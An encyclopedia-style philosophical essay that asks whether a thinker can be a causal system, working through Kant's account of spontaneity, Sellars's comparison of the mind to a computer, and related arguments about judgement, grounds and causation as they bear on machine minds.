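# Can a thinker be a causal system? Judgement, causation and machine minds

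## What is being asked about judgement, causes and reasons

Philosophers of mind and knowledge have long disagreed about whether a thinker could also be a causal system, meaning something whose states all result from earlier states and outside influences. Some argue that it could not, because to judge is to commit oneself to a claim on grounds, and a system that its surroundings merely push into one state or another makes no claim. The Kantian version of this argument draws on Immanuel Kant's contrast between what the mind receives from objects and what it does of itself, while several later versions owe little to Kant. If the argument is sound, a computer cannot think, however well it performs, because it is a causal system. The argument also bears on people, since human brains appear to be causal systems too.

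The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the opposing view back past Kant to the 17th century, when Thomas Hobbes speculated that thinking breaks down into simple operations that a suitably organised physical mechanism could perform. Alan Turing's mathematical account of computation (1936) and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model of neural networks (1943) made this speculation precise. Its modern descendant is the computational theory of mind, which Rescorla's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes as the position that the mind itself is a computational system.

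### The cold room

Suppose a room grows cold. A thermostat on the wall has a switch that closes at a certain temperature and turns on the heating. A device beside it, trained on recordings of people talking in warm and cold rooms, produces the sentence "it is cold" through its loudspeaker. A person in the room judges that it is cold, and says so. All three respond reliably to the same fall in temperature. What does the person do that the other two may not?

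The thermostat example comes from Maraguat (2007), *Apercepción y sistemas causales*. If an event produces a new state in a system, it does not follow that the state is the system's representation of the event. Cold air changes the thermostat, but this does not show that the change represents, to the thermostat or to the heater, that the room has become colder. For readers who find the thermostat debatable, Maraguat adds a punching bag. A blow sets it swinging, but nobody thinks the swing is the bag's representation of the blow. On this view, both cases lack a stance. Someone who believes or knows something takes a position on how things are, and a report that only links an outside event to an inner one does not include such a position.

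Reliable response is very common. Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, points out that a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into kinds by rusting in some and not in others. The talking device is closer to Brandom's parrot, which a trainer has taught to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot does not know that a red thing is coloured, or that it cannot be wholly green, so the noise has no significance for it. Brandom also imagines a wand with a light that goes on whenever it points at something "grivey". The wand's owner could learn that cats and doorknobs are grivey while dogs and windowshades are not, and could apply the word without mistakes, but he would still have no idea what he had learned, because nothing follows for him from a thing's being grivey. For Brandom this is the difference between labelling and describing, since a description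 has consequences and whoever understands it can draw some of them.

The person in the cold room can do this. She infers "the pipes may freeze" from "it is cold", and she takes that remark back if she discovers that she has a fever. Training alone does not put the device in her position, because a learned capacity to respond may still be only a capacity to label. Feeling does not seem to matter either. A parrot is sentient and the device presumably is not, but Brandom, expounding the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, treats that difference as inessential here, since neither is an observer of red things merely through responding to them. The test also does not depend on what the responder is made of, so anyone who objected to a device that could draw the consequences, and withdraw the sentence when they proved false, would need a different argument.

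### Judgement, ground and cause

To judge is to take something to be so, in a way that can be correct or incorrect and that others can ask one to give reasons for. Brandom (2014) traces this idea to Kant, for whom judgements are commitments that the judging subject makes and is responsible for. A knowledge claim is a judgement that someone puts forward as true and as backed by adequate grounds. People can also judge without claiming knowledge, for instance when they act on a hunch they would not defend.

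A ground is a consideration that supports the truth of a judgement, as premises support a conclusion. If the thermometer on the wall reads 12 degrees, that is a ground for judging the room cold, even if nobody looks at it. How closely must a judgement involve its grounds? Ellis, in *La defensa de la espontaneidad absoluta*, answers on Kant's behalf that people issue their judgements for themselves, and that doing so means being conscious of the grounds on which they judge. Less demanding answers are available, and much of the dispute depends on which answer is right.

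Anscombe (1971), in *Causality and Determination*, rejected many philosophers' assumption that a cause makes its effect inevitable. She proposed that causality consists in an effect's deriving from its causes, as a child derives from its parents. Someone who falls ill after a single contact with an infectious patient knows where the illness came from, yet a doctor could not have predicted whether the contact would cause it. A defender of necessity can reply that the contact was only part of the cause, and that the whole cause, including the patient's age and the length of the contact, left no other outcome possible. Anscombe answered that nobody has shown that such a complete set of conditions exists. Steward (2022), in *What does causality have to do with necessity?*, grants that the infection case does not refute the defender of necessity, but accepts Anscombe's conclusion on the basis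 of further arguments. She also observes that most popular accounts of causation are now probabilistic.

In a causal system, earlier states and outside influences produce every state. They act as ordinary or "efficient" causes, such as pushes, currents and chemical reactions, rather than as purposes. The definition allows these causes to leave more than one result possible.

Not all deriving is causal, as Steward remarks, since a conclusion derives from its premises logically. English uses "because" for both relations. "He thinks the room is cold because somebody drugged him" gives a cause. "He thinks the room is cold because the thermometer shows it" gives a ground, and probably a cause as well, since light from the thermometer had to reach his eyes. The writer C. S. Lewis made much of this ambiguity. Lewis (1947), in *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, sets "Grandfather is ill today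 because he ate lobster yesterday" beside "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet". The lobster made the old man ill. Staying in bed did not, but it is a reason to believe that he is ill. (The examples belong to the text of 1960. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles*, argues that Lewis used Anscombe's criticism of the first edition chiefly to improve the argument.)

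Tense helps distinguish an event in someone's thinking from a logical relation. "B followed A in my thoughts" describes something that happened to someone at a certain time, whereas "B follows from A" is always or never true. Lewis writes, "To be caused is not to be proved". Prejudices and delusions, for example, have plenty of causes and no grounds. When people in an argument say "you only think that because you are a capitalist", they give a cause for the belief and imply that it has no ground.

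The hint proves nothing by itself. Nerves in the skin help cause the judgement of the person in the cold room, and she still has good grounds for it. A person can also have grounds without using them. As Lewis notes, one can think "this is glass" without drawing any of the conclusions it supports. It is still contested whether, when someone believes something for a good reason, that reason is one of the causes of the belief or belongs only to what Sellars called the space of reasons, where a state has its place because of what justifies it.

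### Determinism, physical causation and mechanism

Discussions of machines and minds often conflate several theses that can be true or false separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. It distinguishes determinism from theories of causation and from predictability, since a system can obey deterministic laws even if nobody in the world can predict what it will do. There is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could find out.

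The thesis of physical causation concerns what kind of thing causes are. Gabbani (2013) collects several versions of it. In Jaegwon Kim's, one can trace the causes of any physical event back as far as one likes without leaving the physical domain. In David Papineau's, earlier physical events and physical laws determine every physical event, or determine its chances. Because Papineau's version allows for chances, it can be true even if determinism is false. Anscombe borrows an example from Richard Feynman in which a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material. Nothing determines in advance whether the counter will reach the reading that sets off the bomb, but if the bomb explodes, there is no doubt about the cause, and the cause is physical. Conversely, if immaterial souls existed and obeyed strict laws of their own, determinism could be true and the thesis of physical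 causation false.

Mechanism, finally, is the thesis that thinking is mechanical. In logic and mathematics, a method is mechanical if people can set it out in a finite number of exact instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that this differs from the word's everyday meaning. A mechanical method need not be deterministic. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) describes a digital computer with a "random element", whose instructions may include throwing a die and storing the result. Some people said such machines had free will, but Turing did not use the phrase himself. He also wrote that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that uses the digits of π instead would behave in much the same way.

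An argument against one of these theses may therefore leave the others untouched. Someone who refutes determinism has not shown that thinking is free of causes, or that no machine can do it. Anscombe thought that human freedom requires indeterminism, but that indeterminism is not enough, because freedom also involves "the power of acting according to an idea", which nobody ascribes to a radioactive sample. A proof that no list of instructions captures human thought would count against digital computers as thinkers, but the brain might still be a physical system like any other. The argument about judgement is broader because it is directed at all causal systems, deterministic or chancy. If the brain is a causal system, the argument applies to it as much as to a computer.

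### What "causally independent" can mean

Philosophers who make this argument say that a judgement must be in some way independent of causes. This could mean at least three different claims, and readers can easily mistake an argument that establishes the weakest for a proof of the strongest.

**Independence from the input** is the claim that what reaches a thinker from outside does not by itself fix what the thinker judges. For example, two people sit in a room at 16 degrees. One has come in from the snow and finds it warm, while the other has come from a sauna and finds it cold. The claim is true of people, but also of many thermostats. A typical thermostat switches the heating on at, say, 18 degrees and off at 20. At 19 degrees the heating is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling, because the switch keeps its last position.

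Turing's simplest example of a machine shows the general pattern. A wheel with three positions clicks forward once a second unless an outside lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. Let *q*(*t*) be the position of the wheel at time *t* and *i*(*t*) the setting of the lever. Then

*q*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*q*(*t*), *i*(*t*)),

where *f* gives the same position again if the lever is holding the wheel, and the next position if it is not. With the lever on hold, the lamp may be lit or dark, depending on where the wheel stopped. The same holds for any system with a memory that affects what it does: the present input leaves the result open, and the stored state closes it. Even a full record of past inputs would not be enough for a prediction, since one also needs the state in which the machine started. Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester computer of his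 day at about 2 to the power of 165,000.

This is not enough to make anything a thinker. An essay in e-flux (2026) on McCulloch and Pitts notes that the present state of a network with circular pathways may depend on events in the remote past. The network then behaves as if it remembered, but it need not represent the past as past, or have a goal as its reason for acting.

**Independence from all prior causes** is the much stronger claim that no earlier causes, inner or outer, fix what the thinker judges. On this claim, the person in the cold room settles for herself whether to judge it cold, and her earlier memories, habits and brain state and the air on her skin do not settle it for her. "Fix" has to include fixing the chances, as in Papineau's wording. Otherwise Turing's computer with its die would qualify, and throwing a die is hardly what anyone means by making up one's mind. Read this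 way, the claim excludes every machine, with or without a random element, because a machine's earlier states and inputs produce whatever it does. It is the only one of the three claims that excludes machines simply for being machines. It also conflicts with the thesis of physical causation. When the person says "it is cold", her lips move, and if her judgement helps to move them but does not itself result from physical causes, then the causal history of a physical event leads outside the physical domain.

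**Independence of description** is the claim that even a complete causal account of a judgement leaves out what makes it a judgement. The claim does not require a gap in the chain of causes. A physiologist might record everything that happens in two people between the air touching their skin and their saying "it is cold". One sits in a room at 12 degrees. The other has a fever, sits in a room at 25 degrees, and is mistaken. Both records may be complete as physiology, but neither contains the word "mistaken", and nobody could add it without first treating the person's state as a claim about the room. Maraguat suggests that both kinds of account can be true of one system, because people speak of stances and judgements when they describe how it behaves, but find only causes and effects when they analyse its parts.

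Whether the argument rules out machine judgement depends on which kind of independence it says judgement requires. Computers already have independence from their input, so requiring only that does not count against them. If judgement requires independence from all prior causes, then no computer judges, whatever its training or performance, and no test of its behaviour could count as evidence that it does. But the same then goes for people unless they stand partly outside the causal order, so anyone who takes the brain to be a causal system must either reject the requirement or deny that people judge. Independence of description does not settle whether computers judge. An engineer's complete account of a computer would not mention a judgement even if the computer made one, just as the physiologist's records did not, so the omission is no evidence that the computer makes none. One would have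 to find out what else must be true of a system before words like "mistaken" and "justified" apply to it, and whether any machine meets those conditions.

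## Kant's claim that the understanding acts from itself

Kant set out conditions of this kind in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). Scholars cite pages of the first edition as A and the second as B. At A51/B75 he distinguishes two capacities. Receptivity is the capacity to receive representations when objects affect us. Spontaneity is the capacity to produce representations from oneself, and Kant identifies it with the understanding, with which people think and judge. The person in the cold room feels the air on her skin through receptivity, but she also needs spontaneity to think that the room is cold.

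Merritt, in *Reflection, Enlightenment, and the Significance of Spontaneity in Kant*, outlines Kant's idea that the causal order of nature can affect the mind so far as the mind is receptive, but does not determine it so far as it is spontaneous. She remarks that we learn rather little from this until someone explains what such freedom amounts to. Thinking can be spontaneous in Kant's sense even when it is planned, so someone who plods through a long proof is as spontaneous as someone who blurts out the answer.

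### Two ideas and one judgement

Ellis (2017), in *The Case for Absolute Spontaneity in Kant’s Critique of Pure Reason*, uses the ideas of a cat and a mat to show what a judgement adds. Someone who thinks of a cat and then of a mat has only a list of ideas. The list can't be true or false, because it fits a cat on the mat, a cat under it and a cat that has never been near it. Adding the idea of being on something does not help, because the result is still a list, now of three ideas.

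To judge that the cat is on the mat, a thinker has to connect the ideas into a claim about the cat. Ellis draws on an early work in which Kant writes that to determine something is "to posit a predicate while excluding its opposite", and that what determines it is a ground. Someone who judges that the cat is on the mat rules out on some ground that it is not.

Kant argues at B129 to B131 that the connection cannot arrive through the senses, because combination never comes from objects and only the subject can carry it out. The senses may supply the colours of the cat beside the colours of the mat, but not the fact that these belong together. If they supplied that fact as a further item, it would itself need connecting to the rest. The thinker also cannot get the idea of unity by combining first and then inspecting the result, because unless she already takes the cat and the mat to belong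 together in one thought, one idea has merely followed the other.

David Hume attributed such connections to habit. A person who has often seen the sun shine on a stone and then found the stone warm comes to expect sunlit stones to be warm. Kant agreed that people form such associations, and Ellis grants that they may have purely natural causes. But an association concerns only the order of a person's own ideas, while "The sun warms the stone" is a claim about the stone. If that claim is true, it is also true for people without the habit.

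A judgement also needs a single thinker. If one person thinks of the cat and another thinks of the mat, neither has judged where the cat is. Kant writes at B131–132 that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, since otherwise something in me would be nothing for me. He calls this awareness of one's thoughts as one's own "apperception". It is part of the act of judging, whereas introspection is observing one's own state, as when a woman notices that she has been thinking about the cat all morning.

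Interpreters disagree about how much this requires. McLear says in *On the Transcendental Freedom of the Intellect* that most take Kant to mean that a thinker must be able to ascribe her representations to herself. Ellis takes him to mean that every thought is self-conscious from the start and needs no second act to make it so. The phrase "must be able to" seems to favour the first, more modest reading.

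None of this yet rules out a causal account. If the senses do not combine ideas, a mechanism inside the thinker might combine them, and it might also keep track of which ideas belong to the thinker.

### The watch and the turnspit

Kant addressed mechanisms of this sort in lectures of the late 1770s, which survive in students' notes. A watch and a turnspit (a kitchen device that rotates roasting meat) both move by themselves. Each has an inner principle of motion, the spring in the watch and the weight in the turnspit. But a craftsman determined that principle, so Kant calls their spontaneity "automatic", or qualified. Absolute spontaneity is activity from an inner principle that nothing outside has determined.

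A wound watch, like the thermostat, has some independence from its input, but whoever built, set and wound it determined where its hands would point. Interpreters call this qualified kind of spontaneity "relative spontaneity", and any machine with a suitable inner state can therefore have it.

The lecture passage is about free choice, as Ellis acknowledges, so applying it to thought needs an argument. McLear quotes a remark from the same lectures that offers some support: when I say "I think" or "I act", either I misapply the word "I" or I am free.

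Kant returned to the turnspit in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). Some philosophers held that people are free as long as the causes of their actions lie within them. Kant called this a "wretched subterfuge", because a turnspit would then be free too. It is not obvious why inner causes should threaten freedom, and McLear considers three explanations. One is that a chain of inner causes eventually leads outside the person. Kant imagines a "thinking automaton", built and wound up by a supreme craftsman, that mistakes its awareness of its own activity for freedom. Another is that the agent can no longer influence causes that lie in the past.

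Neither explanation rules out a view like Leibniz's, on which all of a soul's states develop from its earlier ones. McLear therefore prefers a third explanation, that a cause operating through its place in time is the wrong kind of cause for thinking. Someone who draws a conclusion from two premises is guided by the logical relation between them, which has no position in time. If whatever happened a moment earlier produces the conclusion, something other than the capacity to infer has produced it. A defender of mechanism will reply that the earlier event may itself have been an exercise of that capacity.

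In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which came between the lectures and the second *Critique*, Kant says that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, independently of alien influences (4:448, the volume and page of the standard German edition). He argues that nobody can conceive of a reason that knowingly lets something else direct its judgements, because the thinker would then attribute the judgement to an impulse and not to reason. Suppose a man learns that a hypnotist planted in him the belief that the room is cold. He may still feel sure of it, but he cannot treat it as his own conclusion until he checks a thermometer or finds some other ground.

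The word "knowingly" leaves open the possibility that something else directs reason without the thinker knowing. McLear gives two answers. The first is that any ground that matters to whether a judgement is rational must be open to the thinker's awareness. The second is that if something else directs reason, then reason does not explain the judgement, whether the thinker knows it or not. The second answer may be right, but it goes beyond 4:448, which concerns how a thinker must regard her own reasoning, and she might be mistaken even if she has to regard it that way.

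### Which kind the understanding has

Wilfrid Sellars and Patricia Kitcher ascribe only relative spontaneity to the understanding, and Sellars compared the Kantian thinker to a computer. Robert Pippin and Henry Allison hold that the understanding's spontaneity is absolute. Ellis, Markus Kohl and McLear have each developed a new version of the case for absolute spontaneity.

Ellis relies on B167, where Kant considers the suggestion that a creator implanted in us the rules by which we judge. Kant objects that I could then say only that I am made so that I must judge this way, not that things are this way or that every rational thinker must agree. Ellis extends the objection to every account on which something outside the understanding fixes the understanding's basic principle, including accounts on which judgements arise from earlier mental states by given rules. A thinker who worked this way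 would be aware of how her actual beliefs cohere, but on Ellis's reading Kant also requires an awareness that whatever anyone could know belongs to a single body of knowledge.

The argument moves quickly from a rule's origin to its validity. A calculator's engineers chose its rules of addition, and its sums are correct for everybody. Ellis can answer that the calculator is not aware that they are correct. But children learn arithmetic from teachers, and many later see for themselves why it holds. A causal history does not obviously prevent this kind of insight, and Ellis would have to show that it does when even the most basic rules have such a history. He does make clear that absolute spontaneity does not mean that thinkers make up the truth, since the understanding still depends on the senses to give it objects. He argues that depending on what the senses give is different from having it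 determine one's judgement.

McLear's central argument starts from Kant's view of mental capacities as causal powers, each with its own laws. At A294/B350 Kant writes that the understanding cannot err while it acts only according to its own laws, so that errors come from the influence of the senses. The laws of the understanding include those of logic. They differ from the laws of nature, which connect earlier events with later ones. A mental change whose ultimate source lies in nature therefore follows the wrong laws, and Kant does not count it as thinking.

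If a picture of your keys on the table at home flashes into your mind during a conversation, you might judge that you left them there. On McLear's view, the picture simply occurs and is at most relatively spontaneous. The judgement is a rational response to the picture, and you could have withheld it, for example because you knew someone had given you a drug that causes random images. If the words "my keys are at home" merely ran through your head after the picture, that would be association and not judgement.

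This is a plausible account of the difference between judging and having words run through one's head, but it does not show that nature plays no part in producing the judgement. The beads of an abacus obey the laws of mechanics, and if the user moves them properly they also conform to the laws of arithmetic. McLear needs the further premise that one process cannot be subject to both sorts of law in the relevant way, and readers have little reason to accept it unless they already share Kant's view of the mind's powers.

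According to a passage from Kant's logic lectures, quoted in *Kant on Doxastic Voluntarism*, the laws of our understanding and reason necessitate our approval in most cases, and free choice plays no part. McLear thinks this necessity is compatible with freedom, because on his reading a person is free when she is the source of what she does, even if she could not have done otherwise. On this view, someone who accepts "if p then q" and "p", and cannot help concluding "q", is exercising her freedom.

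In *Kant on Freedom, Nature and Normativity*, Kohl applies Kant's phrase "under the idea of freedom", from the same page of the *Groundwork*, to belief as well as action. He uses it against the naturalist, who holds that natural causes necessitate everything, including thought. The principle that every natural event has a necessitating cause does not come from the senses. On the naturalist's own account, it must come from psychological processes such as Hume's customs, but then he can't claim to accept it for objective reasons. So the naturalist must credit his own thinking with the freedom he denies, and cannot show that freedom is an illusion.

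If this works, it protects the belief in freedom from one kind of attack without proving the belief true. A naturalist can also reject the choice between custom and reason, and say that some natural processes respond to reasons. Kohl's later book, *Kant on Freedom and Rational Agency*, gives freedom of thought the leading role. Rauscher (2025) explains in a review that Kohl takes moral choice to require moral knowledge, and any claim to knowledge to require transcendental freedom. This is the power to begin a series of effects without an earlier cause determining one to do so.

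### Evidence on the other side

Ellis observes that Kant introduces spontaneity in two ways, as the understanding's power to bring forth thoughts and as the free will's power to begin a chain of events in the world. Kant does not say that these are the same power, and Ellis thinks they are not. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant remarks that a being might have reason without its reason being able to determine its choices. Such a being could, in some sense, think freely without having a free will.

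Kant's change of strategy supports the same view. In the *Groundwork* he approached freedom of the will through the spontaneity of reason in general. Three years later he based his case for freedom on our consciousness of the moral law, which he called a "fact of reason". If thinking required absolute spontaneity, and we knew that we think, he would hardly have needed the moral law to argue for freedom. Some interpreters conclude that he had come to grant thought only a logical freedom. McLear considers Karl Ameriks's version of this reading the most sophisticated.

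McLear replies that Kant changed his mind about what he could prove, not about what thinking is. Knowledge of an object requires something given to the senses, and we cannot sense our own acts of thinking. We are conscious of these acts, but cannot know that we, rather than some hidden cause, produce them. Kohl (2019) also defends the absolute reading, but argues in *Kant on Cognizing Oneself as a Spontaneous Cognizer* that even in the second edition Kant never withdrew the claim that we can cognise ourselves as absolutely spontaneous thinkers.

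A803/B831 is the most awkward passage for both. Kant says experience proves that people can resist an immediate impulse for the sake of a distant benefit. He then asks whether reason might itself be subject to further influences when it prescribes laws for such actions. If it were, what we call freedom would turn out to be nature with regard to "higher and more remote efficient causes". He leaves the question open because the answer makes no difference in practical matters.

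McLear suggests that Kant wrote the passage before he had settled his view, or that he was using "practical freedom" in a weak sense. McLear also accepts the consequence that, for all we can know, we may only seem to reason. But this does not quite fit Kant's wording, because Kant supposes that remote causes determine reason and still describes it as prescribing laws. If reason under the influence of nature were no reason at all, Kant should have said that nothing would then be prescribing laws.

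Merritt's account suggests a more modest interpretation, on which spontaneity is above all a matter of thinking for oneself. Kant describes a student of Christian Wolff's philosophy who knows the whole system by heart, but who cannot find another definition if somebody disputes the one he learned. Kant calls him "a plaster cast of a living human being". Merritt points out that the student must still be thinking in some sense, since he can follow what implies what within the system. He lacks the ability to see for himself how a rule applies. Elsewhere Kant says that the greatest scientific discoverer differs only in degree from the most laborious imitator. Spontaneity in this sense comes in degrees, unlike absolute spontaneity, since either something outside has determined the inner principle or nothing has.

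### Caused in experience, free in itself

Kant made room for freedom without weakening causation. At A549 to A550 he says that if we could investigate a person's power of choice to its foundations, we could predict every action with certainty. In *Kant’s republican conception of freedom of will*, Kleingeld quotes his comparison of such predictions to the calculation of eclipses and, from the next page of the German edition, his claim that every intentional action has a free causality as its ground.

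Kant reconciles the two by distinguishing appearances from things in themselves. An appearance is a thing as we experience it, in space and time. A thing in itself is a thing as it is independently of how it appears, and Kant denies that things in themselves are in space or time. Suppose the person in the cold room judges at noon that it is cold. In experience, her judgement has causes earlier in the morning, which have causes of their own. But she is in time only as an appearance. As she is in herself, she may be the source of the judgement, and no earlier event can determine her. Kant's best-known statements of this solution concern action, but McLear's account of thinking depends on it just as much.

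Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, stresses how little Kant claims for the solution. Kant says only that the idea of freedom contains no contradiction and does not conflict with the causal order of nature, not that he has proved freedom real, or even possible in the nature of things. The idea that water is an element also contains no contradiction, yet water is a compound and, on a widely held view, could not have been anything else. Pereboom adds that a claim without contradiction can still be incredible, such as the claim that beings from another planet will enslave humanity within a year. He thinks belief in transcendental freedom is credible enough to meet a minimal standard, but finds Kant's practical reasons for holding it controversial.

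Kant's view also raises a difficulty about identity, because at 5:95 of the second *Critique* he ascribes freedom to the same being whose actions nature determines. If the woman in experience and the woman in herself are one being, then earlier causes both do and do not determine her to judge. A Kantian will say that they determine her as an appearance and not as she is in herself, but it is hard to be sure that this distinction removes the contradiction. If they are two beings, there is no contradiction, but it is unclear why the freedom of one should count as the freedom of the other.

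Without the distinction, a reader cannot hold both that causes determine everything in time and that judging is absolutely spontaneous. She can accept gaps in the causal order, which Kant dismissed as handing people over to "blind chance". She can settle for relative spontaneity. Or she can follow Allison, who, as Merritt reports, treats spontaneity as an idea under which we must conceive of thinking if it is to be subject to norms, not as a claim about what sort of thing a mind is. Allison's view is close to independence of description. Kant's points about combination and the "I think" still hold on any of these options, but only the first leaves a reason to deny that any causal system can judge.

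Keeping the distinction has a drawback too, because it weakens the argument against machines. If a complete chain of causes in experience does not prevent a person from judging freely, a complete chain of causes in a computer cannot by itself prove that the computer does not judge. Kant would answer that we are conscious of our own acts of thinking and have no comparable reason to credit a watch with any. That is an argument about evidence, and it no longer depends on the watch being a causal system.

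### Westphal's doubt about determinism

Kenneth Westphal questions whether there is a conflict to resolve. In *How Kant Justifies Freedom of Agency*, he argues on Kant's own grounds that causal determinism about human behaviour is unjustified speculation, because rational belief must match the evidence and nobody has the evidence for determinism. Westphal rejects Kant's doctrine of appearances and things in themselves, so readers who also reject it can still take his approach.

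*Kant's Critique of Determinism in Empirical Psychology* explains why, for Kant, we cannot justify any definite causal judgement in psychology. Kant ties causation to substance, meaning something that persists while its states change, and his principles about substance, cause and interaction work only as a set. But he argues that we have no knowledge of the self as a substance, since the "I" in "I think" does not present us with a lasting object. We therefore cannot apply the principles to the self. *Kant, Causal Judgment & Locating the Purloined Letter* (Westphal, 2017) adds that to know something about a particular thing, we must locate it in space and time, because even a very detailed description may fit several things or none. We can locate a stone that the sun has warmed by pointing to it, but we cannot point in the same way to a self in which one thought produces the next.

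Kant's comparison with eclipses is hard to reconcile with this, and Westphal has to treat it as claiming more than Kant was entitled to. A more serious objection is that people have brains as well as thoughts. Physiologists can locate a brain and trace many causes in it, so the lack of a substantial self does not put thinking beyond causal inquiry. Westphal can reply that such findings fall far short of showing that earlier events fix every judgement, and he seems to be right about determinism. But the brain may be a causal system even if determinism is false, and then the argument about judgement still applies to it. His approach does not help at all with computers, because engineers can locate every part of the machine and follow how each state arises from the one before.

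## Sellars's relative spontaneity and the thinker as a mechanism

Wilfrid Sellars believed that Kant's own arguments allow for a thinker that is entirely a causal system. He set out this view in his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *this I or He or It (The thing) which thinks* (1970). The title comes from the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A346/B404), where Kant uses these words for whatever thinks.

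### What "I think" leaves open

Before Kant, many philosophers had tried to prove from the mere fact of thinking that the soul is a simple and lasting substance. Kant criticised their proofs in a chapter of the *Critique* called *The Paralogisms of Pure Reason*. A paralogism, as Kant defines it, is a syllogism whose form is at fault, whatever its content. Kitcher (2024), in *Understanding the First Paralogism*, quotes the first one in full. In simpler words, it goes like this:

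1. If we can think of something only as a subject, it exists only as a subject and is therefore a substance.
2. We can think of a thinking being, considered merely as such, only as a subject.
3. Therefore a thinking being exists only as a subject, that is, as a substance.

A substance in this sense is something that is not a property or state of anything else. A smile is not a substance, because it is a state of a face. Kant objects that "think of" changes its meaning between the premises. The first premise concerns things and how we can conceive of them. The second concerns only the activity of thinking, apart from any object, and in that activity "I" always stands for whoever is thinking. It follows only that I have to use "I" as the subject of the judgement when I think about my own existence, and I learn nothing from this about what kind of thing I am.

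Sellars described the mistake as a step from features of a representation to features of the thing it represents. When I think "I", I do not represent myself as an aspect of something more basic, but I may still be one. Similarly, a city has streets even though the dot that stands for it on a map has none. Kitcher complains that Sellars does not consider why anyone would find the step plausible. Her own explanation is that every judgement needs a thinker as its subject, but we perceive no features of this thinker, so we cannot conceive of it as a property of anything else. It therefore seems to fit the definition of a substance.

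The proof that the soul lasts through time has a similar fault. Kant grants at A363 that I ascribe my thoughts at different times to one "I", but the underlying subject might have changed in between, with each subject passing its thoughts on to the next. Sellars compared this to the materialist idea that a person's thoughts are states of a system of particles that keeps losing and gaining particles. Maraguat calls the general result the thesis of neutrality, because "I think" is neutral about what does the thinking and leaves open that the thinker is a human body.

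Kant did not draw this conclusion, as Sellars knew. O'Shea (2017), in *Thought, Freedom, and Embodiment in Kant and Sellars*, explains that on Sellars's reading Kant claims to know that the "I" is not a material substance, partly because matter in space consists of many parts and nobody can explain the unity of "I think" in terms of them. Karl Ameriks, a historian of Kant's theory of mind, goes further, holding that Kant took thinking beings to be immaterial in themselves. Maraguat replies that this is little help to opponents of materialism, since for Kant stones are not material in themselves either.

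Neutrality shows only that "I think" does not rule out thinking bodies, so Sellars needed a positive account of how a material system could have thoughts. He modelled thought on speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he can claim the first explicit functionalist treatment of states such as beliefs and intentions. On a functionalist view, something is a particular thought because of the part it plays in the whole system, not because of what it consists of. For example, the thought that it is cold typically arises when someone feels the cold. It leads to other thoughts, such as that the pipes may freeze, and to actions such as closing the window. If neurons can play this part, perhaps other components can too.

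### The computer comparison

If the thinker is part of nature, its earlier states and the objects that affect its senses cause all its states. Yet Kant says I am also conscious of being active when I combine representations in a judgement. Sellars reconciled these claims by treating this activity as relative spontaneity, the kind Kant allowed to a watch. He modelled it on a computer running a logical program. Sachs argues in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons* that Sellars brought Kant into line with natural science by drawing on behaviourist psychology and cybernetics, including Norbert Wiener's work on feedback loops.

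Maraguat works through the comparison with a computer. A computer delivers no results until somebody enters data or its sensors change state. Suppose the reading from its sensor in the cold room drops to 3 degrees. Following its rules, the program searches the memory for records relevant to the reading, finds that water freezes at zero and that a colder night is forecast, and concludes that the pipes may freeze. The reading contained nothing about pipes; the computer itself carried out the search and drew the conclusion.

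Still, the computer began to search only because the reading changed, and it had its records and rules only because people had stored the records and a programmer had supplied the rules. If it had learned its rules from examples, the examples would also have come from outside. Sellars borrowed a phrase from Kant and called the computer "a cause the causality of which is caused". The computer causes a warning to appear on a screen, but other things have put it into the state in which it can do so. He described its condition as a form of passivity, though not sheer passivity.

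Sellars called a mind of this sort an *automaton spirituale*, or thinking automaton. It applies concepts only when challenged from outside, and its responses, however varied, all come from fixed dispositions. He took Kant's words "the thing which thinks" as a hint of this possibility, because Kant later defined a thing as something to which nobody can impute anything. On this reading, an automaton might think without being responsible for what it did.

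The comparison shows that a system can be active in reaching a result even though outside causes started and equipped it. It does not settle whether the computer judges that the pipes may freeze. A functionalist will say that it does if its states play the right role, but someone who thinks that judging takes more than this will say that the machine only produces the sentence. Sellars came to think that the automaton lacked something, though not because it had causes.

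### Caused but not compelled

Sellars suspected Kant and many other philosophers of assuming that everything in a deterministic world is passive. On this view, a thing acts on others only because something else has already put it into the state in which it acts. Sellars answered that "The past is not something with respect to which we are passive", even if determinism is true.

A woman is passive when a gust of wind blows her through a door, because something else is acting on her. If she closes the window because she judged a minute ago that the room was cold, her earlier judgement helps to cause what she does, but it does not overpower her. O'Shea sees this as Sellars's version of a familiar compatibilist idea, that we act under compulsion only in certain circumstances, when what Kant called "foreign causes" force us. He also mentions that Sellars distinguishes causally relevant circumstances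 from the "pseudo-circumstances" to which global determinists appeal. A locked door is a circumstance that keeps her in a room, but the state of the universe a thousand years ago is not, even if it and the laws of nature together determine that she will stay.

Opponents can grant all this about the word "compel" and still share Kant's worry that nobody can influence past causes. If such causes fix what the woman will judge, the judgement may not be up to her. Sellars's point does not resolve this worry, because it concerns compulsion and not control. It does show that even if a system's states have causes, it does not follow that its surroundings merely push it about.

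The same reasoning also supports the case for the computer. Its stored records are by now part of it, much as the woman's memories are part of her. Anyone who calls the computer partly passive because programmers equipped it would have to explain why the woman is not partly passive too, since parents and teachers equipped her.

### Acting for the sake of principle

Sellars looked to purposes for the difference between us and a mere "conceptualizing machine". As Merritt reports, he thought that such a machine would have a far poorer mental life than ours. It might recognise objects, but we could not use it as a model to explain how people philosophise, think up plots for novels or reflect on what to do. Even ordinary observation involves purposes. Someone searching a room pays attention to what is relevant to what she is looking for. Sellars held that Kant's first *Critique* leaves out such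 purposes but presupposes a mind that has them.

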